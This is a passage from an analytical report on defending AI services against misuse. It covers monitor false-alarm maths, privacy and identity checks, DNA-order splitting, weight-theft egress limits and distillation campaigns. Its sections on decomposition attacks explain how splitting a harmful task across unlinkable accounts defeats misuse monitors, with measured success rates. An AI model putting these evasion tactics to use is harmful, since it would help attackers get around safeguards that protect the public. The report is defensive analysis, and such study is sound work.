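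| Sun and colleagues (TwinGate) | More than 76% | Under 0.2% of harmless requests |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026, at 10 harmless conversations to 1 harmful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026, at 100 to 1 | 66% | 1.5% of harmless conversations |
| Pramod and colleagues, reading the whole conversation | 96% | Up to 10% of harmless conversations |

All of them also come from tests in which attacks were far more common than they are likely to be in real traffic, where, as Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is rare.

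As an illustration, suppose a service has a million accounts, one of which is malicious. Its monitor detects 99% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones, which is better than any result in the table. The monitor will almost certainly flag the attacker, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest users, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

In general, if a share *m* of accounts is malicious, and the monitor flags a share *d* of malicious accounts and *f* of honest ones, then

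share of flags that are right = *md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

When *m* is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing here, but cutting false alarms tenfold would make about one flag in a hundred correct.

A second stage of review can do more. Suppose reviewers examine every flagged account, confirm 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirm 1% of the honest ones:

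| | Malicious accounts (expected) | Honest accounts | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1 | 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 0.99 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 0.94 | 10 | About 1 in 12 |

A one-in-12 chance that an account belongs to an attacker is enough to justify a closer investigation, but a provider that banned all of these accounts would ban 11 honest users for each attacker. Investigating 1,000 accounts at 15 minutes each would also take 250 hours.

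The improvement depends on reviewers making different mistakes from the monitor. An honest virologist may look suspicious to both for the same reason. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of the honest accounts the monitor flagged, 200 honest accounts would remain, and only about one in 200 confirmed accounts would be malicious. Reviewers therefore need evidence the monitor didn't have, such as where the person works or what the project is.

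Repeating the check produces more false alarms, as it does with monthly plutonium balances. If the monitor checked each of the million accounts independently every month with the same 0.1% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 12,000 of them at least once in a year.

A monitor's flags are much more likely to be right when it screens a more suspicious group. If one account in 1,000 were malicious among customers who asked about a particular dangerous subject, the original monitor's flags would be right about half the time. But decomposition can keep an attacker out of that group.

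### What developers keep, and the privacy objection

Developers already connect evidence across conversations when they investigate misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and gave it small, innocent-looking tasks. According to Brown and colleagues (2026), Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together separate sessions. Anthropic also banned the accounts involved. Its research system Clio groups millions of conversation snippets to find coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic had published no figures on how well this works.

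A provider can review a user's past requests only for as long as it keeps them. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic's consumer terms allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them.

A fixed retention period gives a monitor the same weakness as a rolling limit. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, a monitor can never review the whole of a six-month project. Keeping flagged conversations longer helps only if the relevant ones looked suspicious at the time. Keeping a running risk score after deleting the text wouldn't help a monitor work out how an old question fits with a new one.

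Storage is also a practical limit. In TwinGate's tests, one processor with 40 GB of memory could hold about 6 million requests, which a service handling 1,000 a second would receive in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar entries to a quarter of their original number caused little loss of accuracy, but reducing them to 15% caused a noticeable decline. They say merging also improves privacy, although a merged entry still contains information from the original requests.

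The privacy objection to monitoring is that it means watching everyone to find very few people. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". People ask AI models about their health, their legal troubles and their marriages. Thieves could target a store of those questions, and courts could order the provider to hand it over. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using their method.

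If software does nearly all of the reading and people see only the rare cases it selects, most users are protected. But in the example with a million accounts, reviewers would still look through the conversations of about 1,000 innocent users to find one attacker. These innocent users would probably include many doctors and scientists with good reasons for their questions.

Liao and colleagues also point out that some companies already store past chats so that their models can remember a user's preferences. But a user who turns on a memory feature benefits from the stored chats, and has not necessarily agreed to having them searched for signs of crime.

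Providers could instead use the monitor that stores only 30 prompts per user, which needs much less data than one that stores everything. However, it uses a single-prompt detector to choose which prompts to keep, and that detector may miss the parts of a split task because each one looks harmless. Detecting split tasks better therefore tends to require keeping more ordinary conversations, and no design in these papers avoids that trade-off entirely.

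A provider that doesn't keep a customer's data can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to insist that their data not be kept. The provider could refuse such terms for its most hazardous models, or ask the customer to keep the records and run the monitor itself. A customer that ran its own monitor could catch a rogue employee, but the provider would have to trust the customer to report what it found.

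## Linking accounts to the people behind them

A personal budget works only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same person. With a cap of 100 answers per account, someone with 50 accounts that the provider can't connect can get 5,000 answers. Monitoring users' histories has the same problem, because that person's activity is split into 50 short histories, and each may look harmless.

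Accounts are linked when the provider can tell that they belong to the same person or group, for example because they share a payment card or send requests from the same network. The number of accounts can be far higher than the number of people behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

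### Identical logs, different outcomes

Bowen Sun and four colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, two of whom also worked on TwinGate, studied what a provider can do about accounts it can't link. Their paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, and three accounts each ask for one of them. The accounts might belong to a student, a network engineer and a software tester who have never met, or to one attacker who combines the answers on a computer the provider can't see. The provider's logs could be identical in both cases. Any rule that uses only the logs would then have to treat the cases alike, so it would either give the attacker all three answers or refuse at least one innocent person.

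Risk scores, summaries and draft answers that the provider computes from the logs will also be the same in both cases, so a more capable monitor doesn't solve this. To tell the cases apart, the provider needs information from outside the logs.

It can still refuse some requests and accept that some of the refusals will fall on honest users. The attacker needs every piece of the task, so the cheapest defence is to refuse the piece that honest users want least. If honest users make 40 requests for the first piece, 25 for the second and 10 for the third, refusing the third piece stops the attack at a cost of ten wrongful refusals. Tossing a coin to decide whether to refuse it stops half of all attacks, at an average cost of five. In general, the lowest success rate that a defender can hold the attacker to is

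attacker's success rate = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Here *B* is the number of wrongful refusals the defender will accept, and *D* is the number needed to block one piece of every task, choosing the piece of each task that causes the fewest wrongful refusals. The formula assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and that nothing in the logs distinguishes the attacker's requests from legitimate ones. It also assumes that the defender knows exactly what each request is for, so real monitors will do worse.

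The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for pieces of harmful tasks. For that collection *D* is 1,998, so complete protection would require wrongly refusing 17.5% of the requests. A defender who protected every task equally but could refuse only 1% of the requests, or about 114, would leave the attacker with a 94% success rate.

### When honest users are recognisable

Defence is much easier if honest users return under accounts the provider recognises. For example, if the same security firms ask for a certain kind of tool every week while attackers arrive with new accounts, the provider can serve the regulars and refuse the newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement the researchers tested, this stopped every attack limited to one attempt and wrongly refused about 0.8% of harmless requests. Across hundreds of randomly generated arrangements, which were less favourable, the attacker's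 median success rate was 80% when wrongful refusals were capped at 1%.

The advantage shrinks if the attacker can try again. To stop someone who makes *R* attempts at a piece, the provider has to refuse all *R* of them, and an honest newcomer who tries again will also receive *R* refusals. A cap on refused requests therefore covers fewer people. If the provider may refuse a share *β* of harmless requests, and full protection against a single attempt would mean refusing a share *d*, then

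attacker's success rate = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*)))

In the favourable arrangement, with *d* at 0.8% and *β* at 1%, the attacker never succeeds with one attempt per piece. The success rate is 37% with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

Part of this rise occurs because the cap counts refused requests. If it instead counted honest jobs that never get through, extra attempts would not change the formula. But repeated attempts also give the attacker information, because the attacker sees whether each request gets through, while the provider doesn't find out whether a refusal stopped an attack or turned away a customer.

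### Testing ten policies

The researchers then tested actual monitors on 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that AI services refuse to do when asked directly. Together, the tasks need 365 pieces of functionality, and the 11,393 harmless requests cover the same pieces. A policy could wrongly refuse at most 1% of these matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

Of the ten policies, one applied no defence, eight were monitors that a provider could deploy, and one used privileged information about exactly what each request was for. None reliably stopped attacks while staying within both caps. The table gives results for a single attempt at each piece, and its last row shows a hypothetical defender who also knows who will combine the answers.

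| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best deployable monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge of requests, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge of requests, a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The monitors mostly interpreted the requests correctly, and five of eight scoring methods separated the pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. The monitors failed because honest users and attackers asked for the same things. TwinGate had blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks in its own test, but here the version that stayed within both caps blocked nothing.

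On new kinds of task, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt, and all of them by the second, when harmless requests for the same pieces were plentiful. When there was only one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the best policy held the success rate to 40% at the first attempt, though it rose to 84% by the fifth. Monitoring is therefore more promising for capabilities that few honest people want.

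Nobody knows how common such honest requests are on real services. The researchers used software to write the harmless requests and chose how to group them into accounts. The harmless requests also shared a stock opening that let several monitors identify them until the researchers removed it. All the tasks were synthetic and about cybersecurity, so the percentages may not hold for biology. The result assumes an attacker who can open accounts the provider can't link. The possible remedies either make such accounts harder to open or limit what the attacker can do with the answers.

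### Checking identity

A provider can require proof of identity before opening an account, and attach the budget to the person rather than the account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) recommends stronger identity or payment checks because they make stateful monitoring more useful. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government ID to use some of its advanced models. It accepted each ID for one organisation every 90 days, so one person could in principle verify four organisations in a year.

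An identity check shows that a real person opened the account, but not who uses it. An attacker can pay other people to sign up, or steal a verified customer's credentials, as the criminals with the stolen API key did. Recruiting 50 people is much harder than inventing 50 email addresses, and each recruit might tell someone about the scheme, but a well-funded group could do it.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that doesn't reveal the user's name. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and they appear under a different pseudonym on each service. A later design study, also called *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes existing schemes for proving that a user is a unique human, including one based on iris patterns.

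Such a credential would suit an access budget at a single company, which would know it was dealing with one person without knowing who. But someone who used three companies would get three budgets. The companies couldn't combine these budgets, because the credential is designed to prevent them from recognising that they share a user.

### Anonymity and exclusion

Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy because they link users' names to stored questions that thieves or courts might obtain. A dissident or whistleblower might reasonably stop asking questions as a result. The checks also exclude people who have no official documents, or whose documents the provider doesn't accept.

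If the provider checked only people who ask openly about dangerous subjects, it would miss people who split a dangerous task into pieces. To stop them, it would have to check nearly everyone who could ask for one of the pieces.

A better compromise is to check the identity of everyone who uses the most hazardous models and leave weaker ones open to anonymous users. People without documents would still lose access to the best models, a loss that may matter more as those models become more useful. Personhood credentials help preserve anonymity but do less to prevent exclusion, since an issuer still has to decide what evidence to accept and from whom.

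### Making new accounts expensive

In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system open to all comers can't prevent fake identities unless it relies on some outside proof of identity. Without one it can only make them expensive, as *ZAPs* (2026) summarises the result. If each account costs *c* and allows *b* answers, someone who wants *A* answers has to pay

cost = *c* × *A*/*b*, with *A*/*b* rounded up to a whole number of accounts

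If each account costs $20 and allows 100 answers, an attacker who wants 5,000 answers needs 50 accounts, which cost $1,000. An honest user with one account pays $20. Cutting the limit to ten answers per account would raise the attacker's cost to $10,000, but many honest users would then need several accounts too.

A fee is therefore a reasonable defence against people who want answers in bulk, such as those training an imitation model, but it does little against someone who needs only a few. The attacks that Glukhov and colleagues tested typically used six questions, so even an attacker who opened a new account for each question would pay $120. A fee high enough to matter to that attacker would put off most students. The provider could instead take a large deposit and return it after a year of good behaviour. This would cost honest users less, but an attacker who escaped notice would also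 get the money back.

Payment is also weak evidence that accounts belong to different people, because one person can pay from several cards or wallets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents recorded on blockchains. Among reviews on the Base blockchain with claimed proof of payment, the study flagged 92.6% as the work of fake identities, the same proportion as among reviews with no evidence of a transaction. The reviewers had declared the payments themselves, so a provider that charged each account directly would have better evidence.

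### Approving a project

A provider can ask what the work is for as well as who is doing it. It approves a project, limits the sensitive subjects it covers, and makes everyone working on it share one budget. An attacker gains nothing by opening 50 more accounts if none of them has an approved project.

US institutions that want to hold the most dangerous pathogens must already register with the Federal Select Agent Program, show that they have suitable facilities, have their staff screened and keep strict inventories. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly approve organisations for access to their models with the fewest safeguards.

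Applications need reviewers who know enough virology or network security to recognise a false one. Research changes direction, so a strict approval would make scientists ask for permission again every time they had a new idea. A member of a real project can also misuse its access. The provider has to decide which requests need a project. If it requires one only for obviously dangerous questions, an attacker can still collect harmless-looking pieces of information without one, but requiring one for all of virology would burden thousands of honest people.

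### Delaying the answer

A provider that holds back an answer has time to ask the customer questions or see what other requests arrive. DNA suppliers do something similar when they find a worrying sequence in an order. US guidance from 2010 advised them to contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution before filling the order.

In the Johns Hopkins results, a defender who knew exactly what each request was for, but had to decide on each one as it arrived, had to refuse 22.35% of the matched harmless requests to stop every attack. A defender who could see all the requests before deciding had to refuse 17.12%. Waiting alone lowered the rate but left it far above the 1% cap, because seeing more requests doesn't reveal who will combine the answers. Delay helps much more if the provider uses the time to learn about the customer.

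Delaying answers would inconvenience chatbot users, who expect a response to begin within seconds. Services currently send the first words while the model is still producing the rest. A day's wait might be acceptable for a research report, but not for help with a program that has just crashed. An attacker working on a six-month project could easily wait that long.

### Controlling how people use answers

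The provider can also let customers benefit from an answer without giving it to them. For example, a security company might want to know whether an attack would work on its network. The provider could have the model write the attack code, run it on an isolated copy of the network and send back only a report of what needs repair. Someone who controls 50 accounts can't combine 50 repair reports into a working attack as easily as 50 pieces of code.

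Newer rules for benchtop DNA synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, follow this approach. Under a US policy from November 2026, a machine must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, even though the customer owns the machine.

Running everything for the customer is expensive for the provider, and some customers won't let an outside company copy their network. Even a repair report describes the flaw, which may be enough for a skilled attacker to exploit it. The method also doesn't work for explanations, because a person who has read one can remember it and use it anywhere. It therefore suits software and laboratory machines better than dangerous knowledge.

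### DNA orders split between suppliers

A provider that links all its accounts still can't see what customers get from its competitors. The DNA synthesis industry has had this problem longer than AI companies have. Scientists order custom DNA online from dozens of suppliers. US law restricts complete DNA sequences that could produce certain viruses and toxins, but not the fragments from which a skilled person could assemble them.

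In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested 38 suppliers, with law enforcement's knowledge, by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and the gene for the toxin ricin. They used a pseudonym and gave the address of an office with no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped fragments, which together contained the virus's full sequence several times over. Only one supplier asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it did so because of the ricin. It shipped influenza fragments without comment.

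The test doesn't show how many suppliers failed to recognise the fragments and how many recognised them and shipped them anyway. Several members of the main industry consortium later said they had recognised the fragments but shipped them because each was legal and harmless alone. They could not see what the same customer had ordered elsewhere. Some added that they would lose business if they held up legal orders for checks that their competitors skipped. Several weeks after law enforcement contacts expected to have spoken with each supplier about the results, the researchers ordered undisguised fragments from eight US suppliers outside the consortium, and all eight shipped them.

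Turning assembled DNA into an infectious virus takes further skill, and Edison and colleagues think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains. Their test is therefore better evidence about the suppliers' checks than about how easily someone could cause an outbreak.

In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 US framework would have required suppliers, from 2026, to look for short pieces in multiple orders that a customer could join together, but a 2025 executive order set the framework aside before that requirement took effect.

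The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and keep records for at least eight years.
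- Screening systems need approval from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The direct reports could help the FBI connect split orders, since it might receive reports about one customer from several suppliers. But it will receive reports only of orders that a system has flagged. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports Esvelt's view that someone could still divide an order among suppliers. It also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones and that many older ones are already in laboratories.

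The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover laboratories that take no federal money. A Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). France offers some evidence that legal duties work. After France publicised its controls on longer fragments in 2024, Edison and colleagues saw adoption of screening tools rise specifically among suppliers serving French researchers, including firms that had earlier turned down free tools.

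National rules don't stop buyers from ordering abroad. Edison and colleagues did not test Chinese suppliers, which by one estimate they cite have 40% of the world market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to sell to American customers. That could lead more suppliers to check each order, but it wouldn't by itself link orders placed with different companies.

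To connect split orders, Edison and colleagues propose that researchers register the fragments they need online and receive a digital certificate to send with each order. A shared system would then track regulated fragments across companies and countries without revealing customers' sequences. SecureDNA, a free screening service, has already built a certificate system. Some commercial screening services could also detect split orders if they shared partial matches, but they would first have to solve the privacy problems.

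Shared screening is easier for DNA than it would be for AI answers. Software can compare a fragment with the genome of a known virus and calculate whether two orders fit together. No comparable reference exists for the knowledge needed to attack a network, and an attacker can word the same request in many different ways. A supplier also has to send DNA to a physical address, whereas an AI answer can go to anyone with an internet connection.

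### Sharing misuse reports between AI companies

AI developers share some information about misuse. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, and competitors can learn from these what to look for. But publication can be slow. Anthropic's 2026 account included cases from as early as December 2025, and an attacker could have finished a project before another company read about it.

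A shared budget would require companies to exchange much more than warnings about known attackers. For a budget of 100 answers to apply across three companies, each would have to know how many answers the others had given the same person. They could compare scrambled versions of passport or card numbers without exchanging the numbers, but they would still be building a common record of who uses which AI service and how much. That record would be hard to justify for ordinary customers, would reveal information about each company's business to its competitors, and would miss any work an attacker did on an open-weight model.

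Sharing only the names of banned users is more practical, but it makes mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, reviewers confirmed one attacker's account and, by mistake, about ten honest ones. Those ten people could go to a competitor if only one company banned them, but if every company used the same list, a virologist whom one reviewer had misjudged could lose access to all the leading models at once, perhaps without learning why. A shared list would therefore need stronger evidence than a single company's ban, and a way for people to appeal to someone other than the company that reported them.

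## Preventing copies: stolen weights and imitation models

An attacker who wants a hazardous model without the provider's limits can steal its weights or train an imitation on its answers. Both methods require a lot of data to leave the provider, so the provider can try to cap the total. A cap is more useful against theft, because a thief needs nearly all the weights. An imitator gains something from any number of answers, and the provider's business depends on sending answers to customers.

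### Slowing a theft

An egress limit caps the data that may leave a protected network. As an illustration, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (1,000 GB) and the network lets out 1 GB a day. The whole file would need 1,000 days to leave. A thief who first compressed it fourfold would need 250 days, though compression that strong would usually make the model worse. In general,

days needed = *S* / (*cr*)

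where *S* is the size of the file, *c* is the compression factor and *r* is the daily limit.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind, which the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wants to lower them until even a thief already inside its systems would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. Unusual traffic can also trigger a block. The company considers this control more experimental than its others, and its report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it would delay a theft.

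Because an egress limit resets every day, a patient thief would eventually get the whole file. The limit can still cap the total a thief gets if the developer deletes the weights before the copy is complete. A thief who has 60% of one model when the developer replaces it can't complete the copy with pieces of the next. To protect the terabyte file for three years, even against fourfold compression, the limit would have to be below about 0.23 GB a day, and the developer would have to delete the weights and their backups at the end of that period.

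A limit on outgoing data protects smaller models less. At 1 GB a day, a thief could copy out a 30 GB file in 30 days, or in about a week after fourfold compression. If hazardous capabilities come to fit into smaller models, the same limit will delay theft for less time.

### Why part of a model is worth little

A language model passes text through a long series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Someone with only half of the layers generally can't get answers that are even half as good, because the missing steps ruin the result. For weights, the equivalent of a significant quantity is therefore close to one complete copy.

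A thief with 95% of a model might be able to repair the rest by further training, given enough chips and skill. A cautious developer would therefore set its alarm to trigger well below the full size of the file. It would also add up suspicious traffic over months, because a thief can combine pieces taken at different times.

### Separating theft from ordinary traffic

A limit of 1 GB a day is realistic for a storage system that few people use, but much harder to apply to the machines that answer customers. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so a service that produces 250 billion tokens a day sends out a terabyte of answers. A limit on the total data leaving those machines has to allow for that terabyte, which is as much data as the whole model in the example.

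The provider could instead compare the amount of data that leaves with the answers it has recorded, as a plutonium plant compares its stock with its books. Suppose 1,000 GB leaves each day and the difference between the two figures normally has a standard error of 10 GB, because of repeated transmissions and other overheads. A thief taking 2 GB a day would have a compressed copy of the weights in 125 days. A daily check that raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days would raise an alarm on only about 7% of days during the theft.

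Adding up the differences works better if the errors are independent from day to day. The standard error over 125 days would then be 112 GB, and a single test of the total would detect the missing 250 GB 72% of the time. If all the errors were systematic, the chance of detection would still be 7%. But a provider can count bytes exactly, so it is more likely than a plutonium plant to find and remove the cause of a discrepancy. The comparison requires records that the thief can't alter.

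Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Anthropic also restricts where it stores weights, controls access to its offices and has procedures for destroying old storage media. Partners that run its models on their own machines must adopt equivalent controls, since each additional organization that holds the weights adds to the chance of a leak.

### Insiders, approvals and logs

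Some employees need to work with the weights, so a developer can't lock everyone out. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically.

The second approval makes it less likely that one stolen password or one dishonest employee is enough to gain access, but its protection depends on how carefully reviewers check requests. If they approved 20% of unjustified requests without reading them properly, a thief who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting in. The developer should therefore investigate refused requests.

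Expiry dates on permissions and egress limits are much stronger together than alone, because a thief with a long permission could send the weights out slowly, and one with a fast connection could send them out before the permission expired. With a limit of 1 GB a day, an employee whose permission lasted eight hours could send out at most a third of a gigabyte. Taking the full terabyte would then require 3,000 approvals, or 750 after compression.

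Logs matter more for weights than for plutonium because copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check won't reveal the theft. Anthropic collects its security records centrally and uses software to search them for suspicious activity. It also uses decoys, such as systems that no employee has a reason to open. Decoys avoid many of the false alarms that come with monitoring customers, since almost no honest person will touch them. But logs mostly help a developer respond to a theft. If they reveal it a week after the last piece of the weights has left, the developer can't get the copy back.

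### How strong the protection is

Researchers commonly grade weight security on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation. The report covers 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company that worked on it. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as stopping amateurs, level 3 as stopping organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 as meant for a developer that has become a priority target of a state.

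Anthropic's 2025 protections seem closest to level 3. They included more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's staff worked on security or related tasks. Anthropic designed the protections to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders, employees working for a state, or states themselves. That is a large gap for a hazardous model, because states have the most money to spend on stealing one and the chips to run it.

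Anthropic listed better egress limits and better defences against sophisticated insiders among its next improvements. According to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial guide, the company's 2026 safety policy cites RAND's judgement that protecting weights against states is "currently not possible" and needs help from the national security community. OpenAI encrypts stored versions of Astra, which helps if someone steals a file from storage. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and secure enclaves are meant to protect it while it is running.

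*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres that developers can still work in. It is a first version, and is not evidence that anyone has built such protection.

Even perfectly protecting weights would not protect what employees know about making models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways this knowledge could leak and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak some of it. Egress limits can't prevent leaks of that kind. However, the recipient would still have to train a model, which takes chips and time that a thief with finished weights doesn't need.

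### Training an imitation

Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the other model's answers. The imitator sends many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts, and then train the weaker model on the grades. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

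Early examples were small. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a chat model, on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. The same year, Berkeley researchers found that such imitations copied the style of ChatGPT's answers much better than their factual accuracy. Distillation became a political issue in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood (2026) called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack.

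How many answers an imitator needs depends on what it wants to copy. A few thousand can teach a capable model a format or a way of setting out its reasoning, while a broad range of skills takes many more. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the large campaigns collected. (An exchange is one request and its answer.)

Training on half of a set of answers may provide most of the benefit of the full set, while half of a stolen weights file is nearly useless. Distillation therefore has no equivalent of a significant quantity. A provider that stops a distillation campaign halfway has reduced the damage but can't assume it has prevented it.

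### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

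OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. The memo described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes a passage saying DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from US models for distillation. Neither passage gives the number of accounts or exchanges.

The numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Its September account gave larger figures:

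| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the busiest point |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

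The June and September figures for Alibaba can't be added together because the periods overlap. The totals also include more than answers for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, so others may have served only to answer the customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

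### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this without Anthropic's records. Anthropic also has an interest in being believed, since it competes with the firms it accuses and cites their campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips.

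Three US agencies supported the general accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies may have their own evidence, but some of their details seem inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

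None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly by the time TechInformed reported the story. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, also didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, but failing to respond is weak evidence for or against the accusations.

The imitators' gains are even harder to determine. Just Security cites a Brookings Institution view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to the best US models with far less computing power. The US agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to copy a model, but measuring the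 benefit would require comparing models trained with and without the copied model's answers.

### Capping the number of answers

A cap on each account would have to be very low to stop campaigns like these. Alibaba averaged roughly 860 exchanges per account on its busiest day, which a strict daily limit could have reduced, but Xiaomi averaged only about 13 a day. In the ten days for which Anthropic describes Moonshot's network of 5,380 accounts, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests. That is fewer than six a day per account, which is less than many honest customers send.

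Lifetime budgets have the same difficulty. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a budget of 1,000 would have run out only on the busier accounts. A budget of 100 would have been a real obstacle, forcing the companies to open 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000, but it would also have made Claude useless to most programmers. Identity checks would make the extra accounts harder to open.

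An imitator can also get some answers without an account of its own. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Each of those people might have stayed well within a personal budget, but the buyer's total would still have been large, and Anthropic could not count it when the requests were made.

### Making answers more expensive

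The provider could charge more per answer. At the 4.4 cents estimated earlier for a short exchange with Claude Fable 5.2, sixteen million exchanges would cost about $700,000, and 151 million would cost about $6.6 million. The real campaigns mostly used other models, and their exchanges may have been much longer. A tenfold price increase would raise the larger bill to $66 million. Some imitators might give up at that price, but so would many of the provider's customers. Higher prices also wouldn't deter an imitator that pays with stolen cards or uses stolen credentials, as Anthropic says many of the networks do.

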